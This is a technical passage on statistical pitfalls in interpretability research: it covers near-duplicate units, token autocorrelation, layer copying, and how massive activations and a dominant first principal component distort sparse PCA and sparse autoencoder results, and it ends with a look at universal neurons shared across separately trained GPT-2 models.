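A sparse method may also choose arbitrarily within a group of near-duplicates. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and a regression needs weights that add up to 1. The L1 penalty is 1 for the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so all three are equally good. If the neurons are nearly identical, which one the method keeps depends on small chance differences. The squared penalty in the elastic net breaks the tie in favor of (0.5, 0.5), because it is 0.5 for those weights and 1 for the other two.

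Not every method with an L1 penalty behaves this way. *Grouping effects of sparse CCA models in variable selection* (Liu, Long and Shen, 2020) compares two forms of sparse CCA. The standard form limits the variance of the weighted sum of units. With two identical units, it has many equally good solutions, some of which use only one of them. The simplified form instead limits the length of the weight vector, as in the last section's example with ten duplicates. Spreading the weight over the identical units raises the score, so this form keeps both if the L1 bound is loose enough.

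Liu and colleagues also bound how much the weights of two correlated units can differ. If the simplified form gives two units weights of the same sign and the limit on length is active, the weights differ by at most a constant times √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between the units. The bound is zero for identical units. In simulations and in data that link brain imaging to genetics, the simplified form kept or dropped groups of correlated variables together, while the standard form picked a few from each relevant group.

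The penalized matrix decomposition also limits the length of its vectors, so it should tend to keep near-duplicates together. That avoids an arbitrary choice between them, but they can then take up most of the list.

Fixing the number of units makes the choice among them arbitrary again. If a layer has ten near-duplicates and the limit is five, there are 252 equally good sets. Two runs could return sets with no neuron in common, but if the pairwise correlation is 0.9, the summed activations of those sets would have a correlation of 0.98. When two runs select different units, one should therefore compare their scores across tokens before concluding that they found different signals.

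Near-duplicates also interfere with stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010. This method repeats the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps the units that appear in most of the results. With ten near-duplicates and a limit of five selected units, each unit appears about half the time. A cut-off of 80% would reject all ten, although every run found the same signal. The alignment score of Xu and colleagues, which similarly compares loading vectors, would be about 0.5. Grouping near-duplicates first and counting how often the method selects any member of each group avoids this problem.

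Near-duplicates can also cause the opposite error. If there are exactly five of them and the limit is five, the method selects all five every time, so they pass the test whether or not they carry anything of interest.

### Tokens that resemble their neighbours

A unit that follows the topic or language of a text has similar values at neighbouring tokens. Its lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between its value at one token and its value at the next. Suppose two unrelated units have lag-one autocorrelations of φ₁ and φ₂, and the correlations fall off geometrically with distance. Then n tokens estimate the covariance between the units about as well as

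n_eff = n(1 − φ₁φ₂)/(1 + φ₁φ₂)

independent tokens. This is the effective sample size. The formula depends on φ₁φ₂ because the covariance estimate averages the products of the two units' values, and products h tokens apart have a correlation of (φ₁φ₂)ʰ. If both autocorrelations are 0.9, then 100,000 tokens are worth about 10,500.

If only one of the units varies slowly, φ₁φ₂ is close to zero and autocorrelation has almost no effect, so the problem mainly affects pairs of slow units. With 100,000 tokens, the typical chance correlation between two units is about 0.003 if at least one has no autocorrelation, and about 0.010 if both have an autocorrelation of 0.9. A method that uses the same threshold for every unit will therefore wrongly select slow units more often than fast ones. Among the 4.7 million pairs formed by 3,072 slow units, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.05.

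Even this may be too optimistic for text, because a document's language and topic often stay the same to the end. The formula for correlated units is then a better guide. Suppose a sample has 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the products from any two tokens in a document have a correlation of 0.1. Each document is then worth about 10 independent tokens, so the million tokens are worth about 9,900. If the million tokens came from 10,000 documents of 100 tokens each, they would be worth about 92,000. For the same number of tokens, many short extracts are much more informative than a few long ones, at least for signals that also occur in short extracts.

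### Theorems for dependent rows

Sparse PCA can still find the right direction when rows depend on each other. Wang, Han and Liu (2013), in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis for High Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models*, study data in which each row is a linear function of the previous row plus new noise:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + zₜ₊₁.

They apply sparse PCA as if the rows were independent. If θ is the angle between the estimated and true loading vectors, they prove that, with high probability,

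sin θ ≤ C/(λ₁ − λ₂) · √((k log p/n) · λ₁/(1 − ‖A‖)).

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix, C is a constant, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Dependence between rows raises the number of rows needed by a factor of up to 1/(1 − ‖A‖). This factor is 10 when ‖A‖ = 0.9 and 100 when ‖A‖ = 0.99. The factor of 10 is close to the loss in the example with two slow units. If ‖A‖ stays fixed as the data grow, the error shrinks at the same rate as for independent rows.

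The theorem has several conditions:

- The data are normally distributed and stationary, which means that their statistical behaviour is the same at every position.
- ‖A‖ is less than 1, so the influence of a row fades over time.
- The leading loading vector has at most k nonzero entries, and λ₁ is larger than λ₂.
- The method finds the best possible support, which no fast algorithm can guarantee.

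In simulations, Wang, Han and Liu tested the truncated power method followed by a local search, with 64 to 256 variables, up to 500 rows and values of ‖A‖ up to 0.6. When they plotted the error against log p/(n(1 − ‖A‖)), the results from different settings fell on nearly the same curve, which supports the formula. Signals that last for a whole passage would have a ‖A‖ well above 0.6, so the simulations don't cover them.

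A token in text also depends on more than the previous token. Wang, Han and Liu extend their result to rows that depend on several earlier rows by collecting the transition matrices into one larger matrix, whose norm replaces ‖A‖. But the larger matrix contains identity blocks, which copy earlier rows unchanged, so its norm is at least 1. The factor 1/(1 − ‖A‖) is then infinite or negative, so the extension gives no usable bound.

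*Sparse principal component analysis for high-dimensional stationary time series* (Fujimori, Goto and colleagues, 2021) covers a wider class of stationary data, in which dependence only has to fade with distance. Its theorem for normally distributed data requires a larger L1 penalty when dependence is stronger. The minimum penalty grows with the sum of the maximum correlations between rows at each distance, starting at zero. If this correlation is 0.9 for neighbouring rows and falls geometrically with distance, the sum is 10, compared with 1 for independent rows. A penalty ten times as large would also remove many units with small loadings.

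A second theorem by Fujimori and colleagues allows heavy-tailed data, which contain more extreme values than a normal distribution. This is useful for language models, where a few residual-stream coordinates can have very large values. Both theorems restrict the search to vectors within a fixed distance of the true answer, so they don't cover how to get that close.

A sample of text isn't stationary in any simple sense either, because each document has its own beginning, language and topic. These theorems give reason to think that sparse PCA can work despite dependence between tokens, but they probably aren't a reliable way to calculate how many tokens a study needs.

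### Resampling whole documents

A practical alternative is to treat each document as one observation. To measure uncertainty, a researcher can draw documents at random with replacement, keep all the tokens of each one, and run the sparse method again. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the results reflects the dependence within documents, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate autocorrelation.

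Stability selection also needs to split the data by whole documents. If a strange pattern occurs in only one long document out of 1,000, randomly splitting the tokens puts the pattern in both halves, while splitting by document keeps it in one.

Another check is to choose the units, loadings and penalty on one set of documents, then measure the variance or correlation on held-out documents without refitting. The chance correlation of 0.05 between two unrelated units would average zero on new documents. This check works only if copies of a document, and documents built from the same template, stay on the same side of the split.

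Resampling documents doesn't help with dependence between units. The group of 50 correlated units would have roughly the same variance on new documents, and ordinary PCA would select it again.

### Layers that copy each other

Each transformer layer adds its output to what is already in the residual stream. Suppose the stream starts at zero and every layer adds an unrelated update of equal variance. After layer 10, a coordinate is the sum of 10 updates. After layer 20, it is the sum of 20, including the same first 10, so its values at the two layers have a correlation of √(10/20) ≈ 0.71. Between layers 20 and 21, the correlation is 0.98, even though the layers' updates are unrelated.

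Agreement between layers of the residual stream is therefore not independent replication. If the noise in 32 layers has a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the layers are equivalent to only 1.1 independent layers under the formula for effective numbers. A method such as AJIVE, which looks for patterns common to all layers, would also count an accidental pattern from an early layer as shared if later layers carried it forward.

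One remedy is to analyse what each layer adds instead of the running total. In the example, the updates of different layers are uncorrelated, so the spurious agreement disappears. In a real network the updates are not independent, because each layer computes its update from the stream that earlier layers have written to. If the updates of layers 5 and 20 share a token pattern, layer 20 may be responding to layer 5. That response may be interesting, but it isn't independent evidence for the pattern.

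Separately trained models don't copy from each other, so agreement between them is better evidence. They are still not fully independent if they were trained on the same text, since both may have picked up its quirks. They also process the same tokens during the comparison. If each model's score has a correlation of 0.8 with whether the token is a line break, and the scores are otherwise unrelated, they will have a correlation of 0.64 with each other.

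To correct for this, a researcher can regress each score on simple properties of the input, such as the token's identity and position, and then compare the residuals. A network with random weights is also a useful baseline, because it receives the same input but has learned nothing. Neither check accounts for shared training text. That would require models trained on different text, and even large collections from different sources tend to have a lot in common.

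### Noise that consists of other signals

In statistical models, noise usually means random error that would change if one repeated the measurement. With random operations such as dropout turned off, a trained network always produces the same activations for the same input, apart from rounding. So when one fits these models to activations, the noise term consists mostly of the network's other signals.

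Neuroscientists can separate the variance caused by images from unrelated fluctuations by showing each image more than once, because a brain responds a little differently each time. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* uses recordings by Stringer and colleagues of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, which saw each image at least twice. Stringer and colleagues analysed them with cross-validated PCA, which measures how strongly the responses to the first showing covary with the responses to the second. Suppose the images cause a variance of 1 in a neuron and unrelated fluctuations cause a variance of 3. The total variance is 4, but the covariance between the two showings is 1 on average, because the fluctuations don't repeat.

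With this method, Stringer and colleagues found about 30 dimensions of image-related activity for sets of 32 images and around 1,000 for a set of 2,800. Random fluctuations alone therefore don't explain the large number of dimensions.

In an artificial network, showing the same input twice gives a covariance of 4, not 1, because everything repeats. Researchers could instead use pairs of texts that share the signal but differ in other ways, such as two wordings of the same fact. The covariance across pairs then measures everything the two texts share, including any shared topic or length, so the result depends on how well the researcher designed the pairs.

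Other signals can displace the one of interest, as a single noisy neuron did in an earlier example. *Finite Sample Guarantees for PCA in Non-Isotropic and Data-Dependent Noise* (Vaswani and Narayanamurthy, 2017) describes a case in which a noise direction with 1.2 times the variance of the weakest signal replaces that signal among the leading components. In this case, collecting more data makes the failure more certain.

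Other signals can also be correlated with the one of interest. *Correlated-PCA* (Vaswani and Guo, 2016) studies data in which each row's noise is a linear function of its signal. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 respond to French text and neuron 3 responds to accented letters. If French text and accented letters always occur together, neuron 3 might vary with the French signal at a tenth of that signal's combined strength in neurons 1 and 2. The leading component then tilts towards neuron 3 by 5.7 degrees, and recording more tokens does not reduce the tilt.

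Noise that is correlated with the signal can distort the covariance matrix much more than uncorrelated noise of the same size. If q is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the signal's, uncorrelated noise adds q² to the covariance matrix, relative to the signal's variance, while correlated noise can add up to 2q + q². For q = 0.1, correlated noise can add 0.21, compared with 0.01 for uncorrelated noise.

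The damage is smaller if the noise affects different units in different rows. Vaswani and Narayanamurthy show that if it affects each unit in at most a fraction b of the rows, the contribution falls by a factor of at least 1/√b. To guarantee an error of at most ε, they essentially require

√b(2q + q²)f < 0.45ε,

where f is the variance of the strongest signal divided by that of the weakest. They also require enough rows, but extra rows can't make up for a violation of this inequality.

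The factor f can make the condition very hard to meet. In three videos that Vaswani and Guo examined, f was between 74 and 180, even after they kept only the components that accounted for 90% of the variation. With q = 0.1, b = 0.01 and f = 74, the left side is about 1.6, but ε can't exceed 1, so there is no guarantee.

Vaswani and Guo propose to estimate the strongest signals first, remove them, and then estimate the next group from new rows. The result then depends mainly on the spread of variances within each group. In the video with f = 74, they could divide the signals into six groups, with the largest variance in each at most 2.6 times the smallest. This approach might also help with a network in which a few signals are far stronger than the rest, but it requires clear gaps between the groups.

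When signals are correlated, the best remedy is probably to choose text in which one occurs without the other. French without accents and Spanish with accents would show that neuron 3 follows the accents and not the language. Some signals may always occur together in natural text, so a researcher would have to write artificial inputs to separate them.

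## What the dominant component of language-model activations turns out to be

In a language model's residual stream, one direction often has more variance than all the others combined. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this direction in ten models and traced it to a few extreme values at a few token positions. Sparse PCA selects for high variance, so it will probably find these values first.

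### How much one direction explains

The ten models are GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan recorded the residual stream after each model's middle layer on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. The first principal component (PC1) explained from about 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

For Pythia-160M, they also computed the share at every layer and compared it with the share in three untrained copies with random weights, run on the same text. The table gives the percentage of variance explained at selected points.

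| Point in the network | PC1 | PC2 | PC1, untrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.5–4.9 |
| Layer 0 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 4.4–4.6 |
| Layer 1 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 4.2–4.9 |
| Layer 2 | 59.4 | 2.5 | 3.9–5.0 |
| Layer 3 | 92.7 | 0.8 | 3.8–4.9 |
| Layer 6 | 92.4 | 0.7 | 3.8–4.4 |
| Layer 9 | 78.1 | 2.0 | 4.1–4.6 |
| Layer 10 | 45.4 | 8.0 | 4.0–4.5 |
| Layer 11 (last) | 64.0 | 1.9 | 4.1–4.4 |
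| After final normalisation | 6.0 | 2.2 | 3.9–4.1 |

The untrained copies have no dominant direction, so it must come from training.

PC1's exact share depends on the length of the passages. Delisle and Tan cut each passage off at 128 tokens, so first tokens, where extreme values are common, make up an unusually large part of their sample. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% for passages of 128 tokens, 67% for 512 and 33% for 2,049. A study that uses long documents may therefore find a much weaker PC1.

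### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the extreme values "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A value qualifies if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude in the same layer. Massive activations are very rare and always occur in the same coordinates.

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest value | Median |
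|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; punctuation; some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

The values hardly depend on the text. In LLaMA2-13B, the larger of the two in magnitude has a mean of −1,277.5 over 100 passages, with a standard deviation of 14.6.

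Such rare values can dominate the variance because variance grows with the square of their size. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at one token in 100 and close to zero elsewhere, while each of the other 4,095 coordinates has a variance of 1. The first coordinate's variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, or 71% of the total. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) argues that the same values cause another known effect, in which representations in the middle layers appear to become much less varied, then recover.

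The massive activations appear abruptly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks write them. A block here is either the attention or the MLP half of a layer, and in LLaMA2-7B the block that writes them is the MLP of the second layer. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between add values that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the residual stream carries the massive activations forward almost unchanged.

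The MLPs in these models multiply two linear functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For a coordinate k that holds massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that the output is approximately

λₖ(s · h)²,

where h is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and λₖ is a very large constant. All of these coordinates have nearly the same s. When a token's input points along s, they therefore all become extreme together, in ratios set by their values of λₖ. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the values emerge in one layer, and that they keep a stable direction afterwards. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls the process: massive activations appear once its value passes a threshold.

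### Attention sinks and what the model needs

An attention layer gives each token a set of weights over itself and the tokens before it. These weights sum to 1 and determine how much information the token receives from each. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a very large share of the weight although it has little meaning. *House of Cards* (2024) links sinks to massive activations through the query and key vectors, whose inner products determine the weights. Queries tend to point in roughly the same direction as the keys of tokens with massive activations, and away from the keys of other tokens.

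Normalisation helps explain how this works. It divides a token's vector by its length before each block, so if two coordinates are enormous, all the others become tiny. The normalised vector is then almost the same whatever the text, and later layers can use it as a constant. But sinks can occur without massive activations. They remained when Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation to suppress the massive activations. The team could also suppress either the sinks or the massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text.

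Models that already have massive activations depend on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of these values to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing four values of ordinary size had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their averages had almost no effect either, so the model needs their average values but gets very little information from how they vary.

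Delisle and Tan found much the same for PC1. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing every token's PC1 score with the overall average raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with the average for that token position left the loss at 2.60, so PC1 seems to carry little information for this model except where the text starts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and to 4.44 with the position averages, so PC1 carries information besides position in that model.

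They also trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions from the activations. PC1 was nearly useless for these tasks. In eight models, removing it changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. With PC1 alone, accuracy was between 38% and 40%, compared with 79% to 86% for the full activations.

### Outlier coordinates in the final layer

The final layer has another kind of extreme coordinate, one that is extreme for most inputs rather than just at a few tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, ran eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia fragments and called a coordinate an outlier if its median size was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers, out of several thousand coordinates. Most were not outliers in earlier layers.

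In Pythia-12b, setting all 36 outlier coordinates to zero reduced next-token prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random coordinates changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Removing the outliers also increased the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, most often "the". They conclude that these coordinates make the model favor frequent tokens, which is a sensible default because a few words make up much of any text. Five of the eight models behaved this way. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, removing the outliers made little difference, and in Stable-12b it reduced the variety of predictions.

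A dominant coordinate may well have a function, but Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2D* that activation outliers are a by-product of AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. They compared three image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and found that outliers grew more severe with more extensive training. In SigLIP2's ninth MLP, the three strongest singular directions of a layer's weights accounted for 99% of the largest activation, compared with 19% in CLIP. Fine-tuning with a penalty on only the largest singular values reduced the outliers and kept the models accurate.

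These findings can be reconciled. Training may produce extreme values that a differently trained model might not need, and the rest of the network can then come to rely on them. Chavan and colleagues studied image encoders, so their results also may not apply to the outliers that favour frequent words.

### What a sparse method would probably select

None of these studies reports how PC1's loadings are distributed across coordinates, so the consequences for sparse PCA are an inference. The figures for LLaMA2-13B suggest that the loadings are highly concentrated. The two massive activations at its first token average −1,277.5 and −787.8, while the next largest value in the layer is about 51. If the difference between the first token and the others determines PC1, its loadings on coordinates 2100 and 4743 are about 0.85 and 0.52, in some order, and the rest are close to zero. Sparse PCA limited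 to two coordinates would then select these two and lose very little variance.

It would probably select them again at the next layer and at most later layers. Massive activations appear at layer 4 of this model and last until the final few layers. Because the residual stream carries them forward, agreement between layers would not be independent evidence.

The signal the set carries may be little more than "this is the first token". The result would still look excellent, because the set is tiny, explains most of the variance, stays the same on new text and recurs across layers, and setting it to zero badly damages the model.

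The same thing could happen with separately trained models. GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B both have their massive activations only at the first token. If a researcher placed their activation matrices side by side, the strongest shared token pattern would probably mark the start of each text. The selected coordinates would differ between the models but appear to carry the same signal. Standardising the columns removes the advantage of size, but massive coordinates in the same model would still be near-duplicates, and sparse methods tend to select near-duplicates.

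One could test the inference that a few coordinates make up PC1 by adding up the squares of its few largest loadings. A sum close to 1 would confirm it. The test matters most for Pythia, because Delisle and Tan measured PC1 at every layer of one Pythia model but didn't identify which coordinates make it up.

For MLP neurons, the closest evidence comes from DINOv2, an image model in which PC1 explains 96.2% of the variance among image patches. Delisle and Tan ranked neurons by how active they were on patches with extreme values. When they moved the output of the top 50 neurons to an extra token that represents no part of the image, PC1's share fell to 4.0%. Moving only two neurons' output reduced it to 75.7%. A fairly small set of neurons therefore produces the dominant component in this model, though they didn't use a sparse method to find those neurons.

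### Why sparse autoencoders rebuild PC1 differently

An SAE has to reconstruct PC1 along with the rest of the activation, and Delisle and Tan tested whether it does this the same way each time. They mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the 64 most active features for each token and set the rest to zero. Unlike the SAEs described at the start, these have no penalty on the size of the activities.

They trained several SAEs per model from different random starts and measured a feature's importance by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set the feature to zero. A feature counted as matched if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

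One would expect important features to be the most stable. PC1 is an exception because a TopK SAE can rebuild it in infinitely many ways. Suppose the activation is av, where v is the PC1 direction and a is its strength. One feature that points along v can rebuild it, with an activity of a. So can two features,

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u,

each with an activity of a/(2 cos θ). Their components along u cancel, so u can be any direction perpendicular to v.

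With θ = 60°, both features have an activity of a. If another run uses a different direction, perpendicular to both u and v, both runs still rebuild PC1 perfectly, but the features of one run have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with those of the other, well below the threshold for a match.

The same example shows that much of these features' apparent importance comes from broken cancellation. Setting d₁ to zero leaves nothing to cancel d₂'s component along u. The squared error is then a², the same as if both features were missing, and three quarters of it lies along u. In GPT-2, removing only the parts of the top 50 features that lie outside PC1 reproduced 97.5% of the total damage from removing each feature in turn.

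Delisle and Tan call the features that together reconstruct PC1 "tiles". Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another run. Some SAEs also had a single feature that pointed almost exactly along PC1, and this feature recurred every time.

### How a high score can hide a large error

Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The unexplained share of the total variance is then

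U_total = w₁U_PC1 + (1 − w₁)U_rest,

where U_PC1 and U_rest are the unexplained shares along PC1 and outside it. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

U_rest/U_total ≈ 1/(1 − w₁).

Delisle and Tan call this ratio the dominance factor. For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. The SAE leaves 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside PC1.

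The table shows the unexplained variance for nine of the models, and the percentage of the top 50 features that had a match in another run. The last column is for SAEs trained after removing PC1.

| Model | PC1 share (%) | Unexplained, total (%) | Unexplained outside PC1 (%) | Top 50 matched (%) | Matched without PC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 0.44 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 2.04 | 11.3 | 47.5 | 81.0 |
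| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 1.03 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 0.86 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 1.28 | 28.4 | 4.0 | 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 0.83 | 25.5 | 39.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.04 | 33.0 | 6.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 4.67 | 20.8 | 87.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 6.67 | 21.7 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

The formula applies to any method that captures PC1 well, including sparse PCA. If PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance, a handful of coordinates could explain almost 97% of the total while missing nearly all the variance outside PC1. A variance figure for a residual stream therefore means little without w₁ or a separate figure for the variance outside PC1.

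### Removing PC1

Delisle and Tan's main correction is to subtract PC1 from the activations, as in ordinary deflation, and train the SAE on what is left. They add PC1 back when they run the language model on the SAE's output, because the model depends on it.

This raised the match rate of the top 50 features in every model in the table. It also reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others. The likely reason is that a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild PC1 at tokens with massive activations. With an existing SAE, leaving features partly aligned with PC1 out of the ranking gives most of the gain in stability. This excluded at most 4% of the active features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 had a match.

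The corrected rankings also sometimes pick out more useful features. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by changing five features from the top 50. Removing PC1 raised the success rate from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B but to only 2% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and left it at about 64% in Gemma-2-2B.

Removing PC1 helps little where PC1 doesn't dominate. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explains 11% of the variance, and the match rate was 96% before removal and 92% after. Removal also doesn't make SAEs stable in general, since 44% to 68% of all features had a match with or without it.

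Removing PC1 also matters when comparing layers. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs activations from several layers or models using one shared set of feature activations. When Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, only 2.7% of the top 50 features had a match in another run. After they removed PC1 from both layers, 93% had a match.

Subtracting PC1 to choose coordinates requires an accurate estimate of its direction. If the estimate is one degree off, a massive activation of 1,500 leaves a remainder of about 26, far larger than most ordinary values. In Pythia-160M, removing one component raised the match rate from 4% to 86%, and removing a second raised it only to 90%, so removing one seems to be nearly enough for that model.

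### Dropping the tokens responsible

A simpler correction is to leave out the first token of each passage and recompute PC1. Whether this works depends on where the model's massive activations occur. The table gives the percentage of variance that PC1 explains. Special tokens are markers the software adds to the text, for instance to show where the text begins.

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
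|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

In GPT-2, dropping the first token of each passage is enough to stop PC1 from dominating. The same is true of Llama-3.1-8B, but only if the text begins with the usual start marker. Without the marker, PC1 still dominates, presumably because massive activations also appear at later tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B and the Pythia models, dropping the first token hardly helps.

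One can instead drop every token whose activation vector is extremely long, wherever it occurs. In Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer relative of Qwen-2.5-7B, dropping 0.8% of the tokens reduced PC1's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. The result can depend on the cut-off. At layer 30, a cut-off of ten times the median length reduced the share from 75% to 8%, but a cut-off of twenty times removed no tokens.

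An SAE trained on filtered activations reconstructs the dropped extreme tokens very badly, but this is less of a problem when the aim is only to choose units. In that case, filtering by length is probably the best first step, since it leaves the remaining activations unchanged and doesn't require an accurate estimate of PC1. But it would miss a signal that occurs mainly at the dropped tokens, such as one that marks the end of a sentence.

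### Penalising large activities

Adding the usual penalty on total activity, β‖z‖₁, to the training loss of TopK SAEs also largely removes their instability. In the two-feature example, rebuilding PC1 with the pair takes a total activity of a/cos θ, compared with a for one aligned feature. At θ = 60° the pair's penalty is twice as large, so training favours the single feature.

In GPT-2, a penalty of β = 0.3 raised the match rate of the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the unexplained variance outside PC1 both changed by less than 1%. SAEs of the type described at the start had match rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models tested.

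But a stable feature can still mainly reflect PC1. After the penalty, 73% of GPT-2's top 50 features were still partly aligned with PC1, down from 94%, while the number of partly aligned features in the whole SAE rose from 65 to about 1,300. The penalty also doesn't change the dominance factor, since PC1 is still in the data.

The penalty strength, β, needs tuning for each set-up. In Pythia-1.4B, raising β from 0.03 to 0.1 increased the match rate from 46% to 94%. But at β = 10, only about eight features were active per token, and more than half of the variance outside PC1 was unexplained. In separate GPT-2 runs with slightly different training settings, β = 0.3 switched off nearly all the features.

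## Matching individual neurons across separately trained models

The strongest component of a residual stream may mark little more than the start of a text, so it is still unclear whether separately trained models contain small sets of neurons with the same signal. One can look for such neurons without a sparse method by running two models on the same text and comparing their neurons one pair at a time.

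### Excess correlation

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 medium models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They chose such similar models to get a rough upper limit on agreement, since less similar models would probably agree less. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each neuron in the first model, they computed its correlation with every neuron in all layers of the other four models, and kept the highest value from each model.

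They then multiplied the activations of each layer in the other models by a random matrix, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer, and again kept the highest correlation. The excess correlation of neuron i is

average over models m of (highest correlation with a neuron in m − highest correlation with a rotated direction in m).

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) exceeded this threshold. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

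A universal neuron usually had a good match in all four other models. The gap between its best and worst match averaged 0.105. The matches tended to lie at similar depths.

### Why rotation is the right control

Rotating a layer changes only its axes, so methods that compare whole subspaces give the same result before and after. If two models shared only a subspace, a neuron in one would match random directions in the other about as well as it matched real neurons, so its excess correlation would be close to zero.

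*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tests the same distinction by gradually rotating one network's axes and tracking how well they match another network's. It finds that the original axes align better than chance across various architectures and training data. But the advantage can be small. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), the original axes had a higher matching score than random rotations in all 12 groups of language tests, but only by 0.003 to 0.045 on average, and the difference was significant in eight groups. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) finds that another common measure, which checks whether averaging the weights of two networks leaves their performance intact, overstates the similarity of neurons in some respects.

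The rotated baseline also affects which neurons pass. Suppose a layer has 3,072 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and one of them is an exact copy of a neuron in another model. A random direction mixes all 3,072 neurons, so the best of 3,072 random directions has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the copied neuron. The exact copy has a correlation of 1, so its excess correlation is about 0.94.

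Now suppose that a common signal gives every pair of neurons in the layer a correlation of 0.1, and that the copied neuron follows this signal exactly. Random directions pick up the common signal too, and the best of them has a correlation of about 0.76 with the neuron. The excess correlation is then only 0.24, so the neuron fails the test despite having a perfect copy. This is reasonable if the claim is about individual neurons, because the signal can be read from almost anywhere in the layer. But excess correlation therefore gives low scores to neurons that follow the dominant signals, which PCA finds first, so the two methods will often select different neurons.

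### What universal neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test measured how much of a neuron's variance a simple label explained, such as whether the token contains a digit. The most common families were:

| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
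| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as a comma | Most often layers 4–6 |
| Position | The token's position in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout the network |
| Semantic | Topics and contexts, such as places in Canada or non-English text | Not reported |

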